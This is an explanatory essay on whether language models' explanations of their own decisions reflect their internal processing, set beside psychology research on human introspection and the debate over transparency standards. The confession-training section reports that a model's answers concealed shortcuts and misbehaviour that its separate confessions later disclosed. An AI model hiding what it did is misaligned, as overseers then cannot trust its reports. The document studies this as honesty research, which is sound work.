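They then divided each concept's representation, which they had obtained much as Lindsey did, into a part built from these word patterns and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. Yet when they swapped it for another concept's, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size. The remainder's effect disappeared when they prevented later layers from converting it into word patterns.

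Some of this difference follows from the definition, because the researchers picked out the patterns by their effect on what the model says. It is more surprising that so little of each representation is in this form. A model can also use information without representing it in this form. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, it correctly gave an adjective, but the pattern for "adjective" was not among the prominent ones. That pattern became prominent only when they asked which part of speech should come next.

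This could be how an explanation leaves out something that affected the answer. The patient's age might influence the diagnosis mainly through the part of the model's representation of age that it can't readily put into words. Asking directly whether age mattered might bring age into the part the model can report, but the adjective experiment tested what the model could say about a passage, not about the causes of its own answer.

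The method also gives some support to the view that models can identify an injected concept. When Gurnee and colleagues injected the pattern for "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 read the user's message, the model named lightning where the question called for it in its reply, but not earlier. If the injection had only made the model more likely to say the word in general, the word would probably have appeared elsewhere too. Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion may therefore hold for the models they tested but not for every model or every kind of injection. Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as approximate. For instance, its basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

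### Teaching a model preferences that nobody could guess

An injected concept comes from outside the model, but the clinician wants to know which considerations a model weighs when it makes a decision. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment closer to her situation. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, so a model couldn't describe these preferences correctly from common sense.

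Atkinson and colleagues used the same design with open-weight models. Each fictional character has a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. Training shows the model which of two options the character would choose, but never states the weights. An option's score is:

score = (weight 1 × value 1) + (weight 2 × value 2) + … + (weight 5 × value 5)

Each value runs from 0 at the bottom of the attribute's range to 1 at the top. In an example with invented numbers, Prometheus is choosing between two hotels that differ only in noise and guest rating. He gives noise a weight of 100 and guest rating a weight of −40. A quiet, highly rated hotel with values of 0.2 for noise and 0.9 for rating scores 20 − 36 = −16. A noisier hotel with a middling rating, with values of 0.7 and 0.5, scores 70 − 20 = 50. So Prometheus prefers the second hotel, and the model has to learn this from his choices.

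The researchers then ask the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. They ask in a separate conversation, so the model cannot work out the answer by reading its earlier choices. According to Lindsey's summary of the original experiment, the GPT models reported their weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate. This is good evidence that the reports drew on something the models had learned about these particular characters.

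Accuracy doesn't establish that the reports were grounded in the processing that produced the model's choices. Training might have given the model two separate stores of information, one that guides its choices for Prometheus and another that lets it describe his tastes. Its reports would then be accurate, but an engineer could change how it chose hotels without changing its reports.

### When accurate reports emerge

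Atkinson and colleagues looked for this difference inside the models. They trained several sizes of Qwen3 on 100 characters using adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the original network. At intervals they used a model's choices to estimate the weights it was applying, and compared these with the weights it reported. They call the correlation between the two faithfulness, although it measures only whether the reports are accurate.

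Before any training, all but the smallest model scored above zero. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the models used common sense both to choose and to describe their choices, so the two agreed. For example, a model might choose the quieter hotel and say that it cares about noise without consulting anything about how it made the choice. A clinician could easily mistake this kind of accuracy for introspection.

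Once the models had learned arbitrary preferences, they could no longer rely on common sense to report them accurately. Models of every size learned to choose according to those preferences, but among the Qwen models trained in the ordinary way, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to give accurate reports again. In a version with tuned training settings, the choices at checkpoint 1,000 already matched the assigned preferences with a correlation of 0.82, while the reports matched the choices with a correlation of only 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

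To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters from successive groups of layers. The later, more accurate version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the other version did. They hypothesise that a model can report a preference only if the information is available before the layers that put it into words.

They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had not learned to report accurately. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Training only later layers didn't have this effect, so having fewer weights to train can't explain the improvement. This is fairly strong evidence that where a model stores what it has learned affects whether it can report it.

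### Overlap between deciding and reporting

If a report is grounded, some of the components that produce the decision should also produce the report. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. In every pair, both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they used a faster approximation to activation patching to estimate how much every part of the adapter contributed to deciding and to reporting. They calculated how similar the two sets of contributions were, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

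The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the contributions to both deciding and reporting peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but those to deciding peaked at layer 49, too late for the layers that produced the report to use them.

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervening. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of that behaviour. This is much more convincing evidence of shared components than the similarity scores alone.

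The test doesn't require anyone to understand the report, which would be valuable for claims that people can't verify directly. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't yet establish whether a particular model's reports are grounded. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of accurate reporting, but don't treat a low score as strong evidence against it. An accurate model with a low score might be right for the wrong reasons, for example by correctly guessing that age mattered.

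The comparison is also weak because all the accurate models started from the later version of the main model and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so anything else that changed between the two versions could have contributed to the difference. The researchers avoided this problem by also looking at 100 characters within the earlier version alone. The characters that version described more accurately tended to have higher similarity scores, but the correlation was only about 0.2 and could plausibly be close to zero.

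Their experiments with Gemma 4, another family of open-weight models, reproduced only part of the pattern. An accurate version of the 31-billion-parameter model again depended on earlier layers. But the models' reports either improved along with their choices or stayed poor, rather than becoming accurate late in training. The delay may therefore be specific to Qwen or to the way the researchers trained it.

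### Training a model to explain its current behaviour

Developers could also train models directly to give accurate reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small success. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to detect injected concepts and correctly named "volcano", which was not among its training examples. Ferrara trained a model to detect his alterations, and it classified all 200 test runs correctly. So even small models can learn to report some changes to their activations.

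Explaining an answer is harder to teach, because the model's behaviour changes while it is learning to describe it. Guo and colleagues examined this problem with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it questions containing a cue, such as a hint that the answer is A, and asked how its answer would change without the cue. They took the correct replies from the original model's behaviour, by running each question with and without the cue. Training then reduced the following quantity:

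loss = explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

The first term is large when the model gives the correct explanation a low probability. The second is large when its answers to the ordinary questions differ a lot from the original model's. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises that difference.

The penalty reduced the changes in behaviour but didn't prevent them. For example, the original model might have answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The explanation "my answer would change to B" would be true of the original model, whose behaviour supplied the training labels, but false of the trained model.

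On new questions where the trained and original models' behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation usually fitted its own current behaviour. This happened in 79% of cases for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better. If the trained model had only memorised how the original behaved, its explanations should have fitted the original better with or without the penalty.

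Guo and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the answers and explanations depended on the same activations. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint but different behaviour, copied activations from one to the other, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. Across layers and positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because the model has to read the same question for both tasks, so the increase is better evidence that the explanations had become grounded than the 0.89 alone.

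The model's explanations were also mostly accurate for behaviour it had learned separately. Guo and colleagues trained the model to answer invented nonsense questions, but to explain only its answers to ordinary ones. It then correctly described how the hints affected 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions. A model that had never seen these questions explained the answers no better than chance. This suggests that the trained model had learned something more general than a list of explanations.

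It is less clear when training will have this effect. In one experiment, the explanations tracked current behaviour only if at least about 70% of the training labels did. But training Qwen entirely on a Llama model's explanations also worked, even though these initially agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations then matched its behaviour 69% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from its own labels. Changing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the weights, produced evidence against the researchers' own account.

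When the model predicts what it would answer without the hint, it has access to the question, so it could work out that answer afresh without retaining any information about how it reached the first one. The prediction would still help a clinician who asks whether a different age would change the diagnosis, but it wouldn't tell her which steps led from the patient's age to the diagnosis.

### Training a model to confess

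OpenAI has tried a related approach on a much larger model. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for honesty and scored it separately, so admitting to a shortcut did not reduce the reward for the answer. The confessions often disclosed misbehaviour that the answer had concealed, and training made them modestly more honest.

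Confessions are useful for finding out what a model did, but they are weak evidence of introspection. The model can discover that it skipped a required check by rereading its earlier work, and an independent reader might reach the same conclusion from the same text. To show that the model had access to its own processing, a confession would need to draw on something absent from the text, such as an unstated intention. Even then, admitting that it had ignored an instruction to check a patient's kidney function would not explain why the model had recommended a drug.

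### Ordinary questions to deployed models

These experiments give good reason to think that a model's statements about itself are not always imitations of human explanations. Changing a model's activations can change what it reports about them, and training can strengthen this connection. But the clinician's question differs from the researchers' questions in ways that make her less likely to get an answer based on the model's internal processing.

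Concept injection adds a strong pattern unrelated to the conversation, which a model could notice through a mechanism that only detects unusual activity. That mechanism would not detect the influence of a patient's age on a diagnosis, because that influence is part of ordinary processing. The model in the experiment also only has to give one word, whereas explaining a diagnosis requires identifying which of many active concepts affected the answer and how. No injection study has shown that models can do this.

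The preference experiments are closer to a medical decision because they involve weighing several considerations. But the question names all five attributes, each contributes to the score in a fixed proportion, and the researchers know the correct weights. In a real diagnosis, the importance of chest pain may depend on the patient's age, and the deciding factor may be a phrase in a nurse's note that no question mentions. The delay in Qwen's training also shows that a model can learn to use a consideration reliably long before it can report using it, so a good record of correct diagnoses doesn't establish that the model's explanations are accurate.

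Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of cue and leave open whether broader training would work as well. If a developer claims to have trained a medical model to explain itself, clinicians should ask whether the developer tested it on factors absent from that training.

Researchers with access to the model's weights could test whether its ordinary explanations draw on its internal processing. They could take the heart-disease patient in his sixties and replace the activations that carry his age with those from a prompt about an otherwise identical man in his forties, leaving the original text unchanged. If the diagnosis switched to "no", they could ask the model for its reasons. An explanation that drew on the altered processing should change as well, perhaps by treating the man as a younger patient. If it still gave his age as a reason to suspect heart disease, the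 model would probably be relying on the text and its medical knowledge. The researchers would have to keep the altered activations in place while the model wrote the explanation, because otherwise it could read the original age again. They would also need to repeat the test for other factors, since a model's reports might draw on its processing of age but not of chest pain.

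## How people explain their own decisions

Psychologists have disagreed for nearly fifty years about how well people know their own minds. To study this, they change something that affects a person's decision without drawing attention to it, and then ask the person for their reasons. They can't copy a thought from one person into another, as researchers can with a model's activations. The results of these experiments often come up in debates about how transparent AI systems should be.

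### Reasons that leave out the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, interviewers in a shop asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

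In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean–moon", and later had to name a detergent. Those who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these replies didn't match the real effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for one, the number of students who reported it was 2.4 times the number who had probably been influenced.

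Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that his hint had helped. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found did not help. All of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

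Nisbett and Wilson say they chose many of the situations they studied because they expected people to be wrong. Their studies therefore show that people can be confidently mistaken about why they made a simple, recent decision, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

### Explanations that an outsider could have given

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their decisions by consulting shared beliefs about what usually causes what, rather than by observing the actual causes. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he disliked was there.

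This account predicts that outsiders should explain a decision about as well as the person who made it. The stockings study included no such comparison, but others did. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed how each fact would affect such ratings. The researchers then calculated correlations across the five facts:

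| Quality rated | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, a trait for which most people share clear ideas about what counts as evidence. Observers were just as accurate about it, with a correlation of 0.98 between their guesses and the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report isn't evidence of self-awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

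The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation rests on only five points, and a correlation as large as 0.8 would arise by chance about one time in ten with so few. The figures also compare averages. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers warm to the applicant and put off the other half equally. The average effect would be zero, so an observer who predicted no effect would seem perfectly accurate, even if every reader knew how she had reacted. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data in 1978 and concluded that the readers did have some access to their reasons.

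### Defending a choice one did not make

Comparing groups can't show which individuals gave a false explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to identify them in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times in each series of 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

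Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) when they happened. Adding everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. Switches between very different faces were no easier to spot than switches between similar ones. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had switched found no difference in length, detail, emotion or confidence between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones. Some explanations of switched choices could only have been invented afterwards. For example, one participant who had chosen a blonde woman said he had preferred her dark hair. Others still described the original choice, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn face said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too general to fit one face better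 than the other.

The experiment is strong evidence that people can explain a choice they never made as confidently as one they did. It leaves open whether people also invent reasons for their real choices, as in the "radical reading" Johansson and colleagues mention, on which invention is normal and truthful reporting needs proof. The participants had false information about what they had chosen, and someone shown the photograph she did choose may still remember why she picked it.

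Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented choice blindness as a way to revive the abandoned research that Nisbett and Wilson's article had inspired. One early worry was that people had noticed the switches and were too polite to say so, but Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. In another experiment, with faces and abstract patterns, Johansson, Hall and Sikström found that participants often remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen.

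The effect extends beyond photographs of strangers. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), the same group described a tasting stall where they secretly switched the jams and teas shoppers had preferred. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the opposite mistake in *The right face at the wrong place*. People confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. This suggests that people judge whether they got what they chose partly by what they did to get it. In the original experiment, participants had pointed to the right place, which may have made the wrong photograph easier to accept.

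### The speaking half of a divided brain

By studying patients who had had brain surgery, researchers could keep the cause of an action from reaching the part of the brain that explains it. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, a picture shown briefly to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but in most people can't produce speech.

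In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a split-brain patient and a snow scene to his right hemisphere. He then pointed to related pictures from a set that both hemispheres could see. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked about the shovel, his left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow scene, had to answer. Gazzaniga recounts in a post on a Planetary Society site that the patient said the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. According to Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*, he gave this explanation immediately. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constantly tries to explain a person's actions.

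The case shows that someone can explain an action without any information about its cause. But split-brain patients are a very small and unusual group. Discover Magazine's *the last of the split brain patients* reports that countless studies relied on about a dozen people. P.S., the patient with the shovel, was unusual even among them. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga describe him in *A Divided Mind* as the first to have extensive language skills in both hemispheres.

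Researchers have also come to think that the operation divides the mind less completely than they first believed. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* explains that deeper pathways stay intact, that the two hemispheres seem to share one system for directing attention, and that an emotional picture shown to one can affect the other's judgement. In 2017 Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, although they couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides.

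The opposite mistake is also possible. Gazzaniga once flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. Each hemisphere had controlled the pen in turn, but until the researchers worked this out, the two seemed to have communicated.

These revisions mainly concern whether the patients have one consciousness or two, and don't make the explanation of the shovel more accurate. It is harder to say how far the finding generalises, because in most people the two hemispheres can exchange the missing information.

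### Why people produce reasons afterwards

Several theorists have tried to explain why people so readily justify decisions that had other causes. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons once they have already judged. One of his examples is a story about an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention the risk of birth defects or emotional harm, then remember that the siblings used contraception and weren't harmed. Often they end up saying that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is. Haidt compares such a person to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth.

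In Haidt's model, the reasons one person gives can still change another's intuitions, and people sometimes reason their way to a judgement on their own, though he thinks this is rare. The story of Julie and Mark may exaggerate how often people lack reasons. In 2015 Royzman, Kim and Leeman reported that many participants didn't believe that the siblings would come to no harm. Someone who doubts that part of the story still has a reason for her judgement, even if the experimenter has told her not to use it.

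Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber extended the comparison with a lawyer to reasoning in general. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they proposed that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. That would explain why people look mainly for evidence on their own side, which helps them prepare for an argument but makes it harder to find the truth alone. It would also explain why groups can do much better than individuals. In one well-known puzzle, people see four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. Only about one person in ten gets it right alone, but most small groups do after discussing it.

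Mercier later joined Trouche, Johansson and Hall in testing this theory with a version of choice blindness. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Of the participants who didn't notice, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when their original answer had been wrong. So people can spot weak reasons, but they look harder when they think the reasons are somebody else's.

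Fiery Cushman suggested another benefit in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). Habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do, and they can contain useful information that the person has never turned into a belief. Suppose a woman always crosses the road to avoid a certain dog, purely from habit. When a friend asks why, she says she thinks it might bite. That belief wasn't why she crossed, but it may well be true, and she can now use it to plan a walk with a small child. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction. It is only as reliable as the habit behind it, so if the dog is harmless, she has formed a false belief.

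### What people had the chance to report

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought the experiments had asked people for the wrong kind of information. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can report information while they are attending to it and for a short time afterwards. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head can report each intermediate result because she attends to it. But she can't say how she remembered that six fours are 24, because there was nothing for her to attend to before the answer came to mind.

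Thinking aloud during a task may therefore slow people down, but it shouldn't otherwise change how they do the task, provided they only voice what is already on their minds. Asking them to justify each step can change how they do it, because they have to consider things they would have ignored. If they are asked much later, they will have forgotten a good deal and will guess to fill the gaps. Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked people to explain their behaviour afterwards, and had asked about influences they may never have attended to.

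The two sides were closer than this suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they were attending to, what they intended and often what intermediate results they reached. They didn't count this as knowledge of the process. Both accounts predict that people could report the steps of a sum but not the effect of a stocking's position on their choice.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four requirements for a fair test of whether someone is aware of an influence:

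- **Reliability.** Nothing irrelevant to the decision, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should affect the report.
- **Relevance.** The question should concern the information that the person actually used.
- **Immediacy.** It should come during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards.
- **Sensitivity.** The person should have the same cues available when reporting as when deciding.

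Newell and Shanks think the stockings study fails the test of relevance. The shoppers usually examined the pairs from left to right. Suppose a shopper preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the one before. Since the pairs were identical, she would end up choosing the last one. Position would have affected only the order in which she looked, and she would be right to say she had been judging quality. They compare her to someone who chooses the flat she saw on Thursday after viewing others earlier in the week. Nobody would say the day had unconsciously influenced her choice.

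*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that introspection can reveal a decision process but was never supposed to reveal what caused that process. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but the shoppers' answers would still mislead a shopkeeper who wants to know why the right-hand pair sells best. Nisbett and Wilson also didn't ask shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way, so the alternative explanation remains a plausible guess.

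Some critics thought the experiments had shaped the replies. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that participants may have been responding to hints about what the researchers expected, and that the comparison with observers was flawed. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

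Newell and Shanks went further and concluded that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influence on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Their commentators accepted more of the criticism than of the conclusion. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that research hadn't established an "intelligent" unconscious, but warned against inferring that unconscious influences don't exist. Sher and Winkielman (2014) thought that the review understated the evidence for such influences. They also argued that, because of how the mind is organised, people are likely to make some decisions they can't report on.

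### Better questions and better results

Research on expert judgement shows how much the form of the question matters. In a 1972 study, 13 stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to different facts about a share. These stated weights had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights implied by their choices. But it is hard to state one's weights from memory after a long series of judgements. Harries and colleagues instead tested whether doctors could recognise their own. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as those that lower blood fats, for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of weights, one based on their own decisions and the rest on colleagues' decisions, and picked the three that seemed most familiar. The doctors' picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

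Newell and Shanks add that the way researchers construct cases may make a doctor seem to lack self-knowledge. Real patients who are overweight often have high blood pressure too, so a doctor might rely on either fact. If researchers invent patients in whom the two are unrelated, and the doctor still uses sometimes one and sometimes the other, each will appear to have only a moderate effect. The doctor's statement that both are very important will look wrong.

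Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In each of 100 trials, participants chose between two homes to rent, or two films, that differed in nine attributes, such as size and traffic noise for homes. Participants then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The researchers allowed for several shortcuts, such as judging by one attribute alone, whereas earlier studies had assumed that everyone adds up all the weighted advantages of each option. Only about 40% of these participants added up the advantages in this way.

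The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Some participants used only one feature, so they had the easy task of naming it. Without them, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44.

The researchers also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers under better conditions. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and could earn a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. This is good evidence that people know something about their own decisions that an attentive outsider can't work out from their choices.

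It doesn't overturn the stockings study. The researchers listed the nine features, so participants didn't have to identify an influence that nobody had mentioned. Unlike the shoppers, they had also been told at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices.

### When people report their reasons well

People seem to report best on considerations that they noticed and deliberately weighed, especially if they are asked immediately. Newell and Shanks describe work by Lagnado and colleagues in which participants learned to make predictions from several cues and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each cue. Their ratings closely followed the weights implied by their predictions. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was present and fill in what is usually present in similar cases.

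At the other extreme, some influences never enter awareness. In an experiment by W. R. Wilson, people followed a voice in one ear while sequences of tones played in the other. They later said they had heard no tones, and they couldn't tell the old sequences from new ones, but they liked the old ones better. However they were asked, they could not have reported the reason from memory.

Some influences fall between these extremes, because people notice them without realising that they matter. Shoppers could see where the stockings lay, and witnesses to an emergency know that others are present. In experiments by Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, but consistently denied that the others had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson think that people are particularly likely to miss the effects of order and position, things that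 didn't happen (such as a friendly remark that never came), and causes that seem too small to matter. The insomniacs whom Storms and Nisbett interviewed blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked things like an overheated bedroom.

People can also make the opposite error and name an obvious possible cause that had no effect. When a power saw outside the room disturbed people watching a film, 55% said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect. Plausible explanations are more likely to be right in fields with explicit rules and regular feedback. Nisbett and Wilson expect a mechanic to explain fairly accurately how he tells ignition trouble from carburettor trouble, but mainly because he remembers what he was taught.

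People are poor judges of how much insight they have into their own decisions. Participants in the study of homes and films ranged from almost perfectly accurate to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave them questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, along with tests of attention and reasoning, but none reliably predicted their accuracy.

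## Whether models should be held to a higher standard than people

Hospitals accept a cardiologist's stated reasons for a diagnosis without asking how her neurons produced it, even though psychologists have shown that such reasons can leave out the factor that decided the judgment. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued that people who demand more than stated reasons from an algorithm are usually applying a double standard.

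### The argument from equal treatment

Their case rests on how little people understand their own and one another's decisions. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and never realise that this affected the decision. A judge may settle on an outcome she thinks fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, so that judgement gets little scrutiny. Even a judge who states how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing can't say how her brain arrived at those weights.

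Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the reasoning to two premises and a conclusion, which in simpler words are:

1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than human decision-makers.
2. If so, people are wrong to worry that these systems should be more transparent.
3. People are therefore wrong to worry about it.

Zerilli and colleagues objected to proposals such as one made in 2018 by a committee of the UK's House of Lords. The committee wanted to bar any AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. No human official could meet that standard, and enforcing it might block systems that decide better than people do. Zerilli and colleagues do support a legal right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind people give each other.

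The British Psychological Society describes a study whose researchers wrote that people "delude" themselves that they understand human decision-makers, and that holding algorithms to a higher standard may harm society. Their conclusion was about algorithms that are more accurate than people, so it doesn't support using an opaque model that makes more mistakes than a doctor.

### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims

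Zerilli and colleagues describe the explanations people give each other using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's material and the laws of physics. The design stance, which includes mechanistic explanation, relies on its parts and what each part does. The intentional stance involves treating it as a rational agent and working out what an agent with its beliefs and aims would do. Someone playing a chess program can narrow down its next move by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, without reading any code. Dennett judges the use of this stance by whether it predicts well, so the player doesn't need to settle whether the program literally wants anything.

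People normally explain their actions by their goals and beliefs. Mary might say she stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house and thinks she spent too much last week. A record of her brain activity would be far longer and less useful to her friends. Zerilli and colleagues think companies should explain algorithms' decisions at the same level. For instance, an insurer could tell a driver that he would have paid the lowest price if no more than 10% of his driving had been at night.

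In a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that people can often judge a decision from an explanation that refers to beliefs and aims, provided that it lets them predict what the system will do. One of his examples is a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is short, lets people predict the classifier's mistakes and shows that its reason is a bad one.

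Zerilli would require these predictions to be as accurate as the ones people can make from human officials' reasons, though he accepts that it may be impossible to measure how accurate those are. He also accepts that engineers need a deeper explanation when a system malfunctions, and he thinks a reviewer may need one too when a decision rests on a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

### Faulty designs and features without names

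The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2021 that two kinds of situation justify a higher standard for algorithms. One arises when the design is at fault. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max whose crash killed 189 people. Its automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor sent a false reading, the system pushed the aircraft's nose down. Described from the intentional stance, the system believed that the nose was too high and so pushed it down. An engineer couldn't learn from that description that the design should have allowed for a faulty sensor.

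Since Zerilli makes an exception for malfunctions, the two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Günther and Kasirzadeh also accept that design explanations sometimes matter for people. For example, when a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, doctors explain the shouting by the disorder, not by a wish to offend. But engineers can usually examine and change an algorithm's design, while nobody can do this with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people are more responsible for the systems they design than for other people's decisions.

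A single rule could therefore require every decision, whether by a person or an algorithm, to be as transparent as people can make it with reasonable effort. The rule would require more transparency from algorithms only because they can be made more transparent. It would also require less from a language model than from the stability system, because the model's developers didn't write the steps it follows and can trace only some of them.

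The other situation arises when a network relies on features that people have no words for. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a classifier that recognises dogs partly by a combination of pixel values such as:

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. Without a belief to attribute, people can't use the intentional stance to predict what the classifier will do, so by Dennett's test the stance doesn't apply. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people then have to rely on design explanations.

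This argues more strongly against the intentional stance than for the alternative. If nobody can interpret the feature, a design explanation will show how the classifier calculates it but not whether it is a good reason to label the image a dog. Readers can predict many of a language model's answers from the reasons it gives, and researchers have described some of its features, such as those for the rough size of a sum. But these descriptions leave part of the computation unexplained, and that part could contain features that nobody can interpret.

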